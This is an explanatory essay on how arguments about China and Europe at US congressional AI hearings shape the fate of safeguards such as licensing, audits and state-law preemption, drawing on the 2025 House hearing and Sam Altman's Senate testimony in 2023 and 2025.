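# How comparisons with China and Europe in legislative hearings affect which AI safeguards survive

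## How hearings work and what it means for a safeguard to survive

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have debated which legal duties to place on companies that build and use AI. Much of that debate takes place in committee hearings, where legislators question invited witnesses in public. Speakers at these hearings often warn that China will overtake the United States if Congress regulates AI, or that Europe has fallen behind because it regulated.

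A competitor comparison is an argument for or against a domestic rule based on what another country does or has suffered. A race claim is the argument that a rule would weaken the country's position relative to a rival, usually China. A cautionary example is the argument that another country, usually in Europe, adopted a similar rule and suffered for it. The rules in question are safeguards, which are legal duties or limits meant to reduce harm from AI. To judge whether a comparison helped defeat or save a safeguard, a reader needs to know what a hearing is and how much a bill's fate depends on other things.

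### What happens at a hearing

The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Each divides its work among committees, panels of members from both parties who specialise in a field such as commerce or defence. A member of the majority party chairs each committee. At a hearing, the committee listens to witnesses and questions them but does not vote on a bill.

Witnesses can testify only if a committee invites them, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter. Some committees try to cover every reasonable view, while others invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. The minority party usually arranges its own witnesses through informal talks with the majority. If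 most of the minority members ask in time, House rules also give them at least one day with witnesses of their choice. The majority still has more say over which foreign comparisons a committee hears. Industry's share of AI-related witnesses in Congress rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

House committees often want written testimony 24 to 48 hours before a hearing so that staff can summarise it, draft questions for members and give copies to the press, according to a companion guide also titled *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Witnesses from outside government must disclose any federal grants or contracts that they or their organisation received in the current or previous two fiscal years. The rule does not cover donations from private companies, which matters when a think tank testifies about an industry that helps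 to fund it.

At the hearing, each witness briefly summarizes their written testimony aloud. Every committee member then has up to five minutes to question each witness, including the answers, so a member who doubts a claim about European start-ups has little time to test it. Committees can allow longer rounds. They rarely put witnesses under oath outside investigations. Afterwards, members may send further questions in writing, and the committee can print the answers with the transcript.

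The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the printed record of a subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025, contains all of these parts. Four witnesses had five minutes each: Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation; Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; and Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. After the hearing, which lasted two hours and 22 minutes, members had ten business days to submit written questions, and answers from all four witnesses appear at the back of the volume. Members also added nearly forty letters, articles and statements, many from state business groups and consumer organisations. The legal scholar Anu Bradford did not testify, but members included her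 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, which bears directly on the European comparison.

Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to verify a claim. Transcripts must be verbatim or nearly so, and speakers may later correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. A mistaken statistic about Europe or China therefore stays in the record, and readers learn of the mistake only if a member or another witness disputes it, or someone does so in a later letter.

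### From hearing to law, and why most bills die

A bill can advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). On the usual path, a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. The chair decides whether the committee takes it up. If it does, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members propose and vote on changes to the text. A majority vote in committee sends the bill to the full chamber for a possible floor vote. The other chamber must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

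Most bills fail because nobody acts on them. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so a chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by taking no action. Bills that leave committee go on a calendar, and many never reach a floor vote. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, which lets a minority block a bill that most senators support.

*US Congress Legislature*, a page of the LegiScan bill-tracking database, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, or 1.4 per cent. TribLive, using another database, reported that the next Congress enacted 79 of 14,273 measures in its first fourteen and a half months, a pace that would produce the fewest laws in at least half a century. These counts understate how many proposals become law, because Congress often folds the text of one bill into a larger one. State legislatures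 pass a much larger share of their bills. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState.ai, counted 1,208 AI-related state bills in 2025, of which 144, about 12 per cent, became law, though not all of those laws impose duties on companies.

Most safeguards proposed in Congress fail, so a bill that died after a witness invoked China would very probably have died anyway. Showing that the comparison mattered requires more specific evidence, such as an amendment that removed one duty while the rest of the bill went ahead, or a legislator who gave the comparison as the reason for changing their vote.

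A hearing can also come after a committee has approved the provision under discussion. A week before the May 2025 hearing, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The House Rules Committee was still working on that bill on the morning of the hearing. Nothing the four witnesses said about China or Europe could have put the ban in the bill, but members could still use their testimony to defend or attack it.

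### The safeguards in dispute

Some of the main proposals apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue.

- Pre-release licensing would oblige a developer to obtain a government permit before releasing, or in some versions before training, a powerful model.
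- Outside audits bring in an independent examiner to check whether a company meets its legal duties or keeps its own safety promises.
- Safety plans require a developer to write down how it tests for and limits severe risks, and incident reports require it to notify the authorities when something goes seriously wrong.
- Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing employees who report dangers or lawbreaking.
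- Liability rules determine who must pay when an AI system causes harm.
- Child and deepfake protections limit how chatbots may deal with minors and prohibit certain fabricated images, audio or video of real people.
- Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, and sometimes of AI models, to rival countries.

A comparison with China does not affect all of these measures equally. Licensing slows domestic developers, so the claim that the United States is racing China counts against it, whereas export controls aim to slow China. Rules against sexual deepfakes require little of most developers. At the May 2025 hearing, John Joyce, a Republican who warned that state AI laws would hold American companies back, praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act for targeting a specific harm. President Trump had signed the act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, two days earlier.

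### Four outcomes

A safeguard survives when it passes from proposal through amendment and enactment and takes effect with its substance intact. Legislators drop a safeguard when they let its bill die or delete it from a bill that advances. They weaken it when they keep it in the text but cover fewer companies, require less of them, delay the duty or cut the penalties. A safeguard counts as enacted when it becomes law and takes effect with its main duty intact. A later law, or one from a higher level of government, overrides it by canceling it or stopping its enforcement. The same safeguard can have more than one of these outcomes, as when a state enacts a duty and Congress overrides it two years later.

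Weakening is the easiest of these to miss. A bill might require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, publish the findings and fix serious faults before its next release. After amendments in committee, the developer might only have to "consider" an audit, and could use a reviewer from its own staff, keep the findings private and face no fine for doing nothing. The bill would still have a section headed "Independent audits", and a newspaper could truthfully report that the section survived, even though a company could comply without changing anything it does.

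In the United States, the main way to override a safeguard is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. The Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, with or without setting federal rules in their place. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their laws for a set period. The ban in the 2025 budget bill was a moratorium. Thierer, who supported it, told the subcommittee that it would cover most rules on AI models and automated decision systems but not generally applicable laws. A fraud statute that does not single out AI is an example of such a law. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in a statement delivered by a colleague that the ban would suspend state protections with no national bill ready to replace them. A moratorium can disable many safeguards at once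 without a vote on the merits of any of them.

### The two European laws behind the comparisons

When American speakers cite Europe as a warning, they usually mean one of two European Union (EU) laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It lets people see the data a company holds on them, move it to another service, object to certain uses and in some cases have it erased. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data. They must also report data breaches, assess high-risk processing in advance and, if they process data on a large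 scale, appoint a data protection officer, according to EUR-Lex's *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*, an official summary. Firms outside the EU must follow the same rules when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation*. The law's effects are harder to measure because companies had two years to prepare or change their plans before it applied. The GDPR is also not an AI law, so anyone who cites it against an AI safeguard assumes that the safeguard would burden firms in a similar way.

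The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

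These duties take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 February 2025 as the start date for the bans and 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission could not enforce until a year later. So almost none of the Act's obligations applied when the House subcommittee met in May 2025. At that point, anyone who wanted to show measured harm from a European digital law had to rely largely on evidence about older laws, above all the GDPR.

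The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

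The amendment also contains a real counterpart to the hypothetical audit clause. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. The article remains in the Act, but it now requires companies only to take measures to support that understanding. The same amendment also added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Scoring the whole Act as weakened would miss these new bans.

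## Four kinds of comparison, shown in one House hearing

People at AI hearings bring up other countries for different purposes, and each purpose needs different evidence. Some witnesses predict that China will pull ahead, and some explain Europe's weak technology sector by blaming a law. Other speakers recommend a foreign arrangement, or reject a rule because Americans do things differently. All four arguments came up at the House subcommittee hearing of 21 May 2025, sometimes in a single speech.

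### What each argument has to establish

A race claim counts against a particular safeguard only if the safeguard falls on domestic developers in the race and would delay them or raise their costs enough to change their position. The rival must also carry no similar burden, and the loss of position must matter more than the harm the safeguard would prevent. A licence requirement for training frontier models would fall directly on developers in the race. A rule that landlords must tell tenants when software sets their rent would barely affect the companies competing with Chinese developers, except by putting off a few customers.

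For a cautionary example to work, the foreign country must have suffered the harm, and its law must have caused it, rather than its capital markets, languages or something else. The domestic proposal must also share the feature that caused the harm, a condition speakers can easily skip. Even if the GDPR's consent rules cost European websites some of their advertising income, legislators would learn almost nothing from that about whether frontier developers should report serious incidents.

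Speakers who offer a foreign model to copy usually want more regulation. Some American legislators see the EU AI Act as inspiration for consumer protection, as News From The States noted in its coverage of the hearing, while others treat it as a warning. But a speaker can also cite a foreign exemption, or a foreign limit on who may regulate, as a reason to drop a safeguard at home. That argument holds only if the foreign arrangement exists as described, works well there and would suit conditions at home, and if copying it requires giving up the safeguard, which it often doesn't.

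Of the four kinds of comparison, an appeal to national values depends least on what happened abroad. The speaker argues that a rule does not belong in the United States and uses the foreign country as a contrast. The argument holds only if the United States has the tradition in question, the safeguard conflicts with it, and the tradition matters more than preventing the harm the safeguard addresses. A study of European start-ups could not settle the last point, but history can help with the first two. For example, a witness who calls government approval of products un-American has to account for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Representative John Joyce, a Republican critic of state AI laws, cited the FDA's oversight of algorithms used in health care.

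### Questions that assumed part of the answer

The Republican majority's staff circulated a memo two days before the hearing. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* reproduces its three policy questions. The staff asked to what extent differing state laws undermine American competitiveness, which could be answered "not much". They also asked how the EU AI Act serves as a "cautionary tale for overregulation", which assumes that it does, and what strategic risks would follow if the United States let China deploy AI faster. The agenda therefore included a cautionary example and a race claim before any witness spoke.

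Members wanted to discuss the broad ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged that the ban seemed aimed at laws such as Colorado's, which singles out high-risk AI systems, and would also stop common proposals on employment and on the development of foundation models. Most of the 19 states with general privacy laws also had provisions that applied only to automated decisions. MeriTalk reported that the House passed the budget bill containing the ban the day after the hearing, by 215 votes to 214 with one member voting present. The Senate later removed the ban.

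To support this ban, a comparison has to justify suspending every state law the ban covers. Even if Europe's rules for high-risk systems are too demanding, that is no reason to suspend a state law on election deepfakes.

### The comparisons members and witnesses made

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, used two of the four kinds within a minute. He said that if Congress imposed heavy-handed rules, the country risked losing its lead to China, "which is close on our heels". He then said the EU AI Act suffered from many of the "innovation-chilling effects we saw with the GDPR". He acknowledged that the EU was still implementing the Act, so he drew his evidence of harm from the older privacy law. The two arguments support each other in a speech, but either could be true without the other. The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the China passage first when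 it publicised the hearing in *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute combined the arguments. He said American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels effect" and a "Sacramento effect". Through the Brussels effect, EU rules become standards far outside Europe because companies that sell in Europe often apply them everywhere. The "Sacramento effect", named after California's capital, is Thierer's term for excessive state and local mandates. He argued that Europe over-regulated and lost its technology sector, that American states are now copying Europe, and that the United States will therefore fall behind China. He closed by quoting Brett Guthrie, the full committee's Republican chair, who had said that winning against China meant not choosing to "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

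Each link in the argument needs its own evidence, and the claim that states were copying Europe had the weakest support at the hearing. In his written statement, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) said that many of the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year took a "top-down, bureaucratic approach". In his spoken testimony, he made the stronger claim that many of them adopted Europe's heavy-handed approach. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, the witness most opposed to the ban, had already said in her opening statement that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes. She later asked what European law had to do with state laws and said the two had nothing in common.

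Thierer also made the hearing's clearest appeal to national values. He said AI would be "born free or born inside a regulatory cage", and that personal computing and the internet had largely been born free because of choices Congress made in the 1990s. When a member asked about a voluntary federal label for trustworthy AI, he contrasted a flexible American approach with a European one that he called "guilty-by-design". Part of this argument is empirical. If light regulation in the 1990s caused the success of American technology companies, that is a reason to repeat it, regardless of national character. Thierer gave figures for the size of the digital economy in 2022, but the size of a sector doesn't show which policy produced it.

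Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used Europe in the opposite way, as a foreign model to copy. She conceded that its technology laws were imperfect, but "at least they had the guts to do something". She praised Europe's willingness to legislate but didn't recommend a particular rule. Later she disputed the cause assumed in the cautionary example, arguing that high-skilled immigration, public spending on basic research, lenient bankruptcy law and a tolerance for risk explain more of the American lead than the absence of regulation does. Marc Bhargava, the venture capitalist on the panel, whose firm invests in European AI companies, accepted much of this. He pointed to Europe's 24 official languages and many fragmented markets, and said regulation was one of many factors that had held it back, which is a weaker warning than blaming regulation alone.

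Kak adopted the language of a race but redefined winning. She wanted "a race to the top rather than the bottom", with American firms setting a standard for rigour and security. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, said that he did not want the Chinese to lead in facial recognition and asked how to build consumer confidence. Kak replied that fraudulent AI products deter private investment and that states were removing the worst sellers. Her argument uses the race to support safeguards. It holds only if rules against bad products increase investment or use by more than they add in cost, which is as testable as the premise of the usual race claim. She offered no measurements of the gains or the costs.

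Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce used Europe as both a model and a warning. When Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, asked whether he supported the ban, Heather said there was something to learn from Europe because it "would never allow its member states to go out and regulate AI" by themselves. He then said the United States should not be like Europe. He was praising the EU's single set of rules and criticizing its haste, so a careful coder would label the two statements differently.

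The EU, though, is a model for a different policy from the one Heather endorsed. It stops national rules from diverging by passing a common law, whereas the ban would have stopped state rules without putting a federal law in their place. Heather had also told the subcommittee a little earlier that national data protection authorities had applied the GDPR unevenly, which weakens the picture of uniformity.

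Obernolte himself gave the most detailed defence of the ban without naming a foreign country. He argued that two founders in a garage could not cope with a thousand state laws, that it made no sense to spend $500 million on AI for federal agencies while those laws interfered, and that states attached to their own privacy laws had become the main opponents of a national privacy law. The committee therefore had a complete domestic case for the ban, so it is harder to conclude that the comparisons produced the ban.

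### Coding three passages

Researchers need a fixed procedure to count comparisons across many hearings. A simple one records the speaker, the country named, the kind of comparison, the safeguard targeted and the evidence offered. The coder starts a new entry whenever the country or the kind of argument changes.

The entries below follow the official record from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, published an unofficial version on the day of the hearing, with a warning to check the video before quoting. In his list of highlights, he credited Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, with a passage that Kim Schrier of Washington spoke, according to the official record.

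| Speaker | Country named | Kind | Safeguard targeted | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirakis, opening | China | Race claim | "Heavyhanded regulations", none specified | None beyond the statement that China is close |
| Bilirakis, opening | EU | Cautionary example | New obligations on AI developers and deployers, none specified | Harm from the GDPR, asserted without a figure or a case |
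| Guthrie, questioning witnesses | China | Race claim | Government approval before release | The Chinese developer DeepSeek's progress with inferior chips |
| Trahan, opening | EU | Foreign model to copy, in favour of rules | None; she wants federal protection for consumers online | None on effects, only that Europe acted |

The Bilirakis passage becomes two entries because he names two places and makes two arguments. He spoke of additional obligations and heavy-handed regulation without describing any, so the coder records the safeguard as "none specified". Everyone in the room knew about the state laws that the ban covered, but entering them would credit him with an argument he had not made.

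Guthrie's passage is more precise. He objected to the idea that a company would send its algorithm to an "FDA-style entity" and wait for approval "while China is just turning them out". The coder can identify both the duty he opposed, pre-release licensing, and the harm it would cause, delay. The evidence is thinner. DeepSeek had released a strong model despite using chips that Guthrie called worse than America's, which suggests that the American lead was small. Whether an approval process would use up that lead depends on how long it takes. Guthrie gave no estimate of his own, and the one-year wait he later mentioned came from Bhargava's story about audits in Europe. No witness had proposed such an agency in oral testimony. Guthrie's argument against licensing was reasonable, but it did not support suspending state disclosure rules.

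Coders who assume that every mention of Europe is a warning would misread Trahan, so they should record whether the speaker favours or opposes the rule. They should also note her concession that Europe's laws were imperfect, because she was praising the decision to act and made no claim about results.

Some passages that name Europe do not belong in the table because they are complaints about how Europe treats American exporters. Bilirakis complained that American companies had paid 83 per cent of GDPR fines, and Heather replied that Europe had fallen in love with fines. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, worried that the AI Act would become a trade barrier. If these complaints are right, the remedy is to negotiate with Brussels, and the case for or against an American safeguard does not change. Counting them would exaggerate how often members used Europe to oppose rules at home.

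### A passage that would divide two coders

Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, reminded Thierer that he had described China as close behind. She then pointed out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. She asked whether Americans could count on "the same certainty".

One coder would label this a race claim, because Harshbarger began with China's progress and implied that Chinese researchers work under a lighter burden than Americans do. Another would label it a foreign model to copy, because she described a specific Chinese provision and asked whether Americans had its equivalent. Both readings fit her words, but they lead to different tests. A critic of the race claim would ask which duties American researchers faced in May 2025 and whether those duties slowed them down.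 A critic of the foreign model would ask whether the Chinese exemption works and what comes with it. A research exemption makes sense only where other uses are subject to rules, so a legislator who copied the whole arrangement would also regulate generative AI offered to the public.

Thierer replied by talking about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and then about a regime with its own "values of control, surveillance, censorship", which is an appeal to national values. He never said whether Americans could count on a similar exemption.

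One useful way to choose between labels is to ask which premise the argument requires. Harshbarger's exemption might still be worth having if China were years behind, which favours the label "foreign model". But she chose the example because China was close, so a second coder could reasonably label it a race claim. It is better to let each coder work alone, report how often they disagree, and keep both labels for passages like this one. If a researcher forces a single label, the number of race claims will depend partly on who did the coding.

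### Which duty did the damage?

In nearly two and a half hours, speakers rarely named the legal duty that supposedly caused the harm, especially when they discussed the GDPR. Bilirakis, Guthrie and Heather all criticised it, but Fulcher came closest to identifying a provision when he mentioned its rules on sending data across borders. Nobody discussed its consent requirements or breach reports. On the other side, several Democrats and Kak called for data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need, but no speaker pointed out that the GDPR contains that principle or asked how it had worked.

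One cost estimate for the AI Act has the same defect. Guthrie said that a company might pay €330,000 to comply with one of the Act's requirements, and Heather later repeated the figure. Neither identified the requirement, so listeners could not tell whether any American bill contained a similar one.

Guthrie pressed for detail once, asking Bhargava for a couple of things that went too far. Bhargava recalled a clause, probably Article 10, that required datasets to be relevant, representative, complete and "free of errors", and said he had never seen an error-free dataset. This was the most precise criticism of a European duty at the hearing, but it was out of date, and no member corrected him. The Commission's 2021 proposal used that wording, but the Act as adopted requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". Article 10 was also not yet in force, so it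 could explain a fear of future costs but not Europe's past performance.

Bhargava's other example was about enforcement. He said European regulators, or auditors acting for them, had asked AI companies in his firm's portfolio to audit three models and then left them waiting for more than a year. He did not name the law or country. If his account is right, the problem was slow officials, and a legislator could respond by keeping the audit and setting a deadline for the regulator.

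Heather was specific about disclosure, but his claim became stronger during the hearing. In his written testimony in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) said that the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models went further than the AI Act on transparency, "potentially forcing companies to disclose trade secrets to competitors", including Chinese ones. In his opening statement, he acknowledged that the code was not mandatory, then said that it "mandates" disclosure to competitors including China. Answering Guthrie, he attributed the requirement to the AI Act itself, which is binding. Someone coding only this last version would record a definite legal duty as the evidence.

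Of the American duties, Heather tied Colorado's requirement for annual impact assessments most closely to Europe, describing it in writing as in line with EU requirements. In these assessments, companies examine the likely effects of their systems. Kak told the subcommittee that the link to the EU model was "not grounded in fact", and described the Colorado law as disclosure and impact assessment in high-stakes settings. They agreed about what the law required but disagreed about whether it came from the EU model, which matters less than either of them implied. Even if Colorado had copied the duty word for word, using Europe as a cautionary example would require evidence that impact assessments had harmed European companies, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply.

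European figures were also used in place of American ones, which did not exist. Gabe Evans, a Republican who had voted against Colorado's law as a state legislator, asked Heather for data on the financial effect of conflicting state rules. Heather offered the €330,000 estimate from Europe and said he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, because such laws were not yet being enforced.

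The discussion changed when Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, raised one particular duty. She asked Bhargava whether model cards (short standard documents that set out a model's purpose, limitations and training data) should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses, or required across the industry. Bhargava had warned that premature regulation could push innovation offshore and told members that the United States must stay ahead of China, but he answered that the disclosures should be required, as long as the requirement was minimal.

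## Who makes these comparisons and whether they persuade

Bhargava's answers at the House hearing shifted with the question. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, differed more sharply in his answers at two Senate hearings held two years apart, taking nearly opposite positions on government approval of AI models. His testimony helps show who brings foreign rivals into a hearing. It is weaker evidence on whether the comparison changes minds, and most of the evidence on that comes from polls of the general public.

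### One researcher's reading of six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of the testimony into themes. Industry witnesses often voiced three beliefs that senators then adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it advance the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

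This category covers more than comparisons with competitors. Only two of the seven speakers Leach quotes to illustrate it name another country. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, cautioned against "the Chinese model approach" and contrasted it with a European approach based on rights and an American one based on markets. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building its ruling party's values into its AI. Neither was opposing a particular safeguard, and Gupta said in the same statement that "something needs to be done".

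Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself. Leach presents this as part of a distinctly American approach, but the example fits that theme badly. When Coons asked Montgomery about the EU's direction at the same hearing, she replied that the conception of the EU AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

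Leach also argues that industry witnesses first tied AI to American values and that senators then took up the idea. Leach's examples do not establish that order. Leach places a remark about preserving the American lead, by William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the first hearing. Dally testified at the third, on 12 September 2023, according to the witness list in Miller (2023), four months after Coons spoke about China. Industry may still have come first, because Altman told the subcommittee before Coons spoke that American leadership was critical to building AI on democratic values. But the chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke about AI's benefits before any witness did, listing curing cancer among its promises.

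The witness count needs correcting too. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants, or 62.5 per cent, as industry, and writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". But the appendix lists 21 people, with eight classed as technology industry alone and two more, the scientists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academia and industry. That makes ten of 21, or 48 per cent. Adding three people with past or partial industry ties brings the share to 62 per cent, but all three testified at a hearing for insiders' perspectives, and a former OpenAI employee does not represent OpenAI. The remaining eight were four academics, three people from the media business and a state official. Industry was the largest group on every count, but "overwhelmingly" overstates its share.

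Leach does not mention a second coder, so readers cannot tell how often another person would have marked the same passages. Leach also set out to find familiar beliefs about progress and industry-dominated accounts of the public interest, which directed attention to ideas that serve the industry. The representative statements quoted in the article are good evidence that Democrats as well as executives appealed to national values in these hearings. But the article gives no frequencies, so it cannot show how common such appeals were in one subcommittee, let alone in Congress.

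### Altman before the Senate in 2023

The first of the six hearings took place on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether companies should need a licence for these tools. "Yes," Altman said. "We've been calling for this." He agreed that the agency should also be able to take a licence away.

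John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed what amounted to a system of prior government approval, with a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and compulsory audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

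Immediately after securing Altman's support for licensing, Graham said a world organisation for AI would never quite work unless it dealt with China. He did not use this as an objection. Altman replied that there had to be some controls with global effect. Earlier he had told Dick Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chair, that the United States should act first and could then set standards for others, because few companies make the necessary chips and the country has power over them.

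Dally contradicted this at the third hearing, saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because companies publish algorithms widely and anyone can send software around the world. Anyone can copy a published model, but Altman's argument depended on the large numbers of scarce chips needed to train a new one at the frontier. If Altman was right, a licensing rule would not necessarily move development abroad.

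Senators also spoke well of Europe in 2023. Blumenthal said Europe was ahead of the United States on social media and that "we need to be in the lead". Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, acknowledged that the EU was ahead on AI, then called for a national privacy law that would override state ones.

### Altman before the Senate in 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he said when announcing it that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Lima-Strong (2025) published a lightly edited transcript on Tech Policy Press and advised readers to check the audio before quoting.

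Cruz told the four witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulations and that EU standards for the internet had killed technology in Europe. He praised the defeat of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and said lawmakers had overwhelmingly rejected it, although the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. He then asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". He combined a claim about the race with a cautionary example, and asked the witnesses only how great the harm would be.

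Altman said of requiring prior approval, "I think that would be disastrous." Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, agreed. So did Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said that pre-approval requirements, including those of states, "would really slow innovation in the country". Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, said that a patchwork of regulations would cause friction but did not address prior approval, so only three of the four executives are on record as opposing licensing.

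Altman's reasons did not address the question either. He said that the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that America could lose its influence if it restricted training data more than other countries did, or failed to build infrastructure and make chips at home. A government review before release would cause none of these problems. His most relevant point was that customers would turn to foreign products if something prevented American companies from building what people want.

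He gave a better example when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what specifically had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI's new models and features were often unavailable in the EU at launch because of a "long process before a model can go out", but he did not name the law responsible. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until that August, so the delays must have come from other laws or from the company's own preparations. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blamed the GDPR for limiting Europeans' access to the most capable models but did not ask any witness to confirm it.

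### How far Altman had moved

Altman's two positions are hard to reconcile, even if he only ever wanted licences for future systems. In 2023 he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle complex problems as well as people can. In his written statement for the Commerce Committee, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident that the field would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office. By the test he had given Hirono, the need for licensing was closer in 2025 than in 2023, yet the statement did not propose it.

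Altman had not turned against all regulation. A few minutes before Cruz's question, he told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach made a lot of sense to him. The EU AI Act takes that approach. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He gave this as the reason for the change and mentioned neither China nor Europe.

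Altman was also less supportive of smaller duties in 2025 than in 2023, when he wanted to require independent audits. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked him about voluntary evaluations, Altman praised outside testers but did not ask Congress to require them. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

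Much else had changed between the two hearings. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, ChatGPT had passed 500 million weekly users, and states were considering AI laws of their own. Altman told Lummis that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult, and he favoured a single light federal framework. A company that expects a friendly federal government and stricter states has a reason to stop asking for licences whatever China does. The transcripts fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that the race with China had changed Altman's mind.

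### Panels, chairs and advertisements

The choice of witnesses also helps explain the difference. In 2023, two executives, Altman and Montgomery, testified with Marcus, a scientist and founder of AI companies who asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Altman wanted a new agency, and Montgomery opposed it. All four witnesses in 2025 came from companies that sell chips, computing power or AI systems, so nobody on the panel was likely to defend prior approval when Cruz asked about it. Stanford HAI has counted a growing share of AI witnesses from industry, which should make such panels more common.

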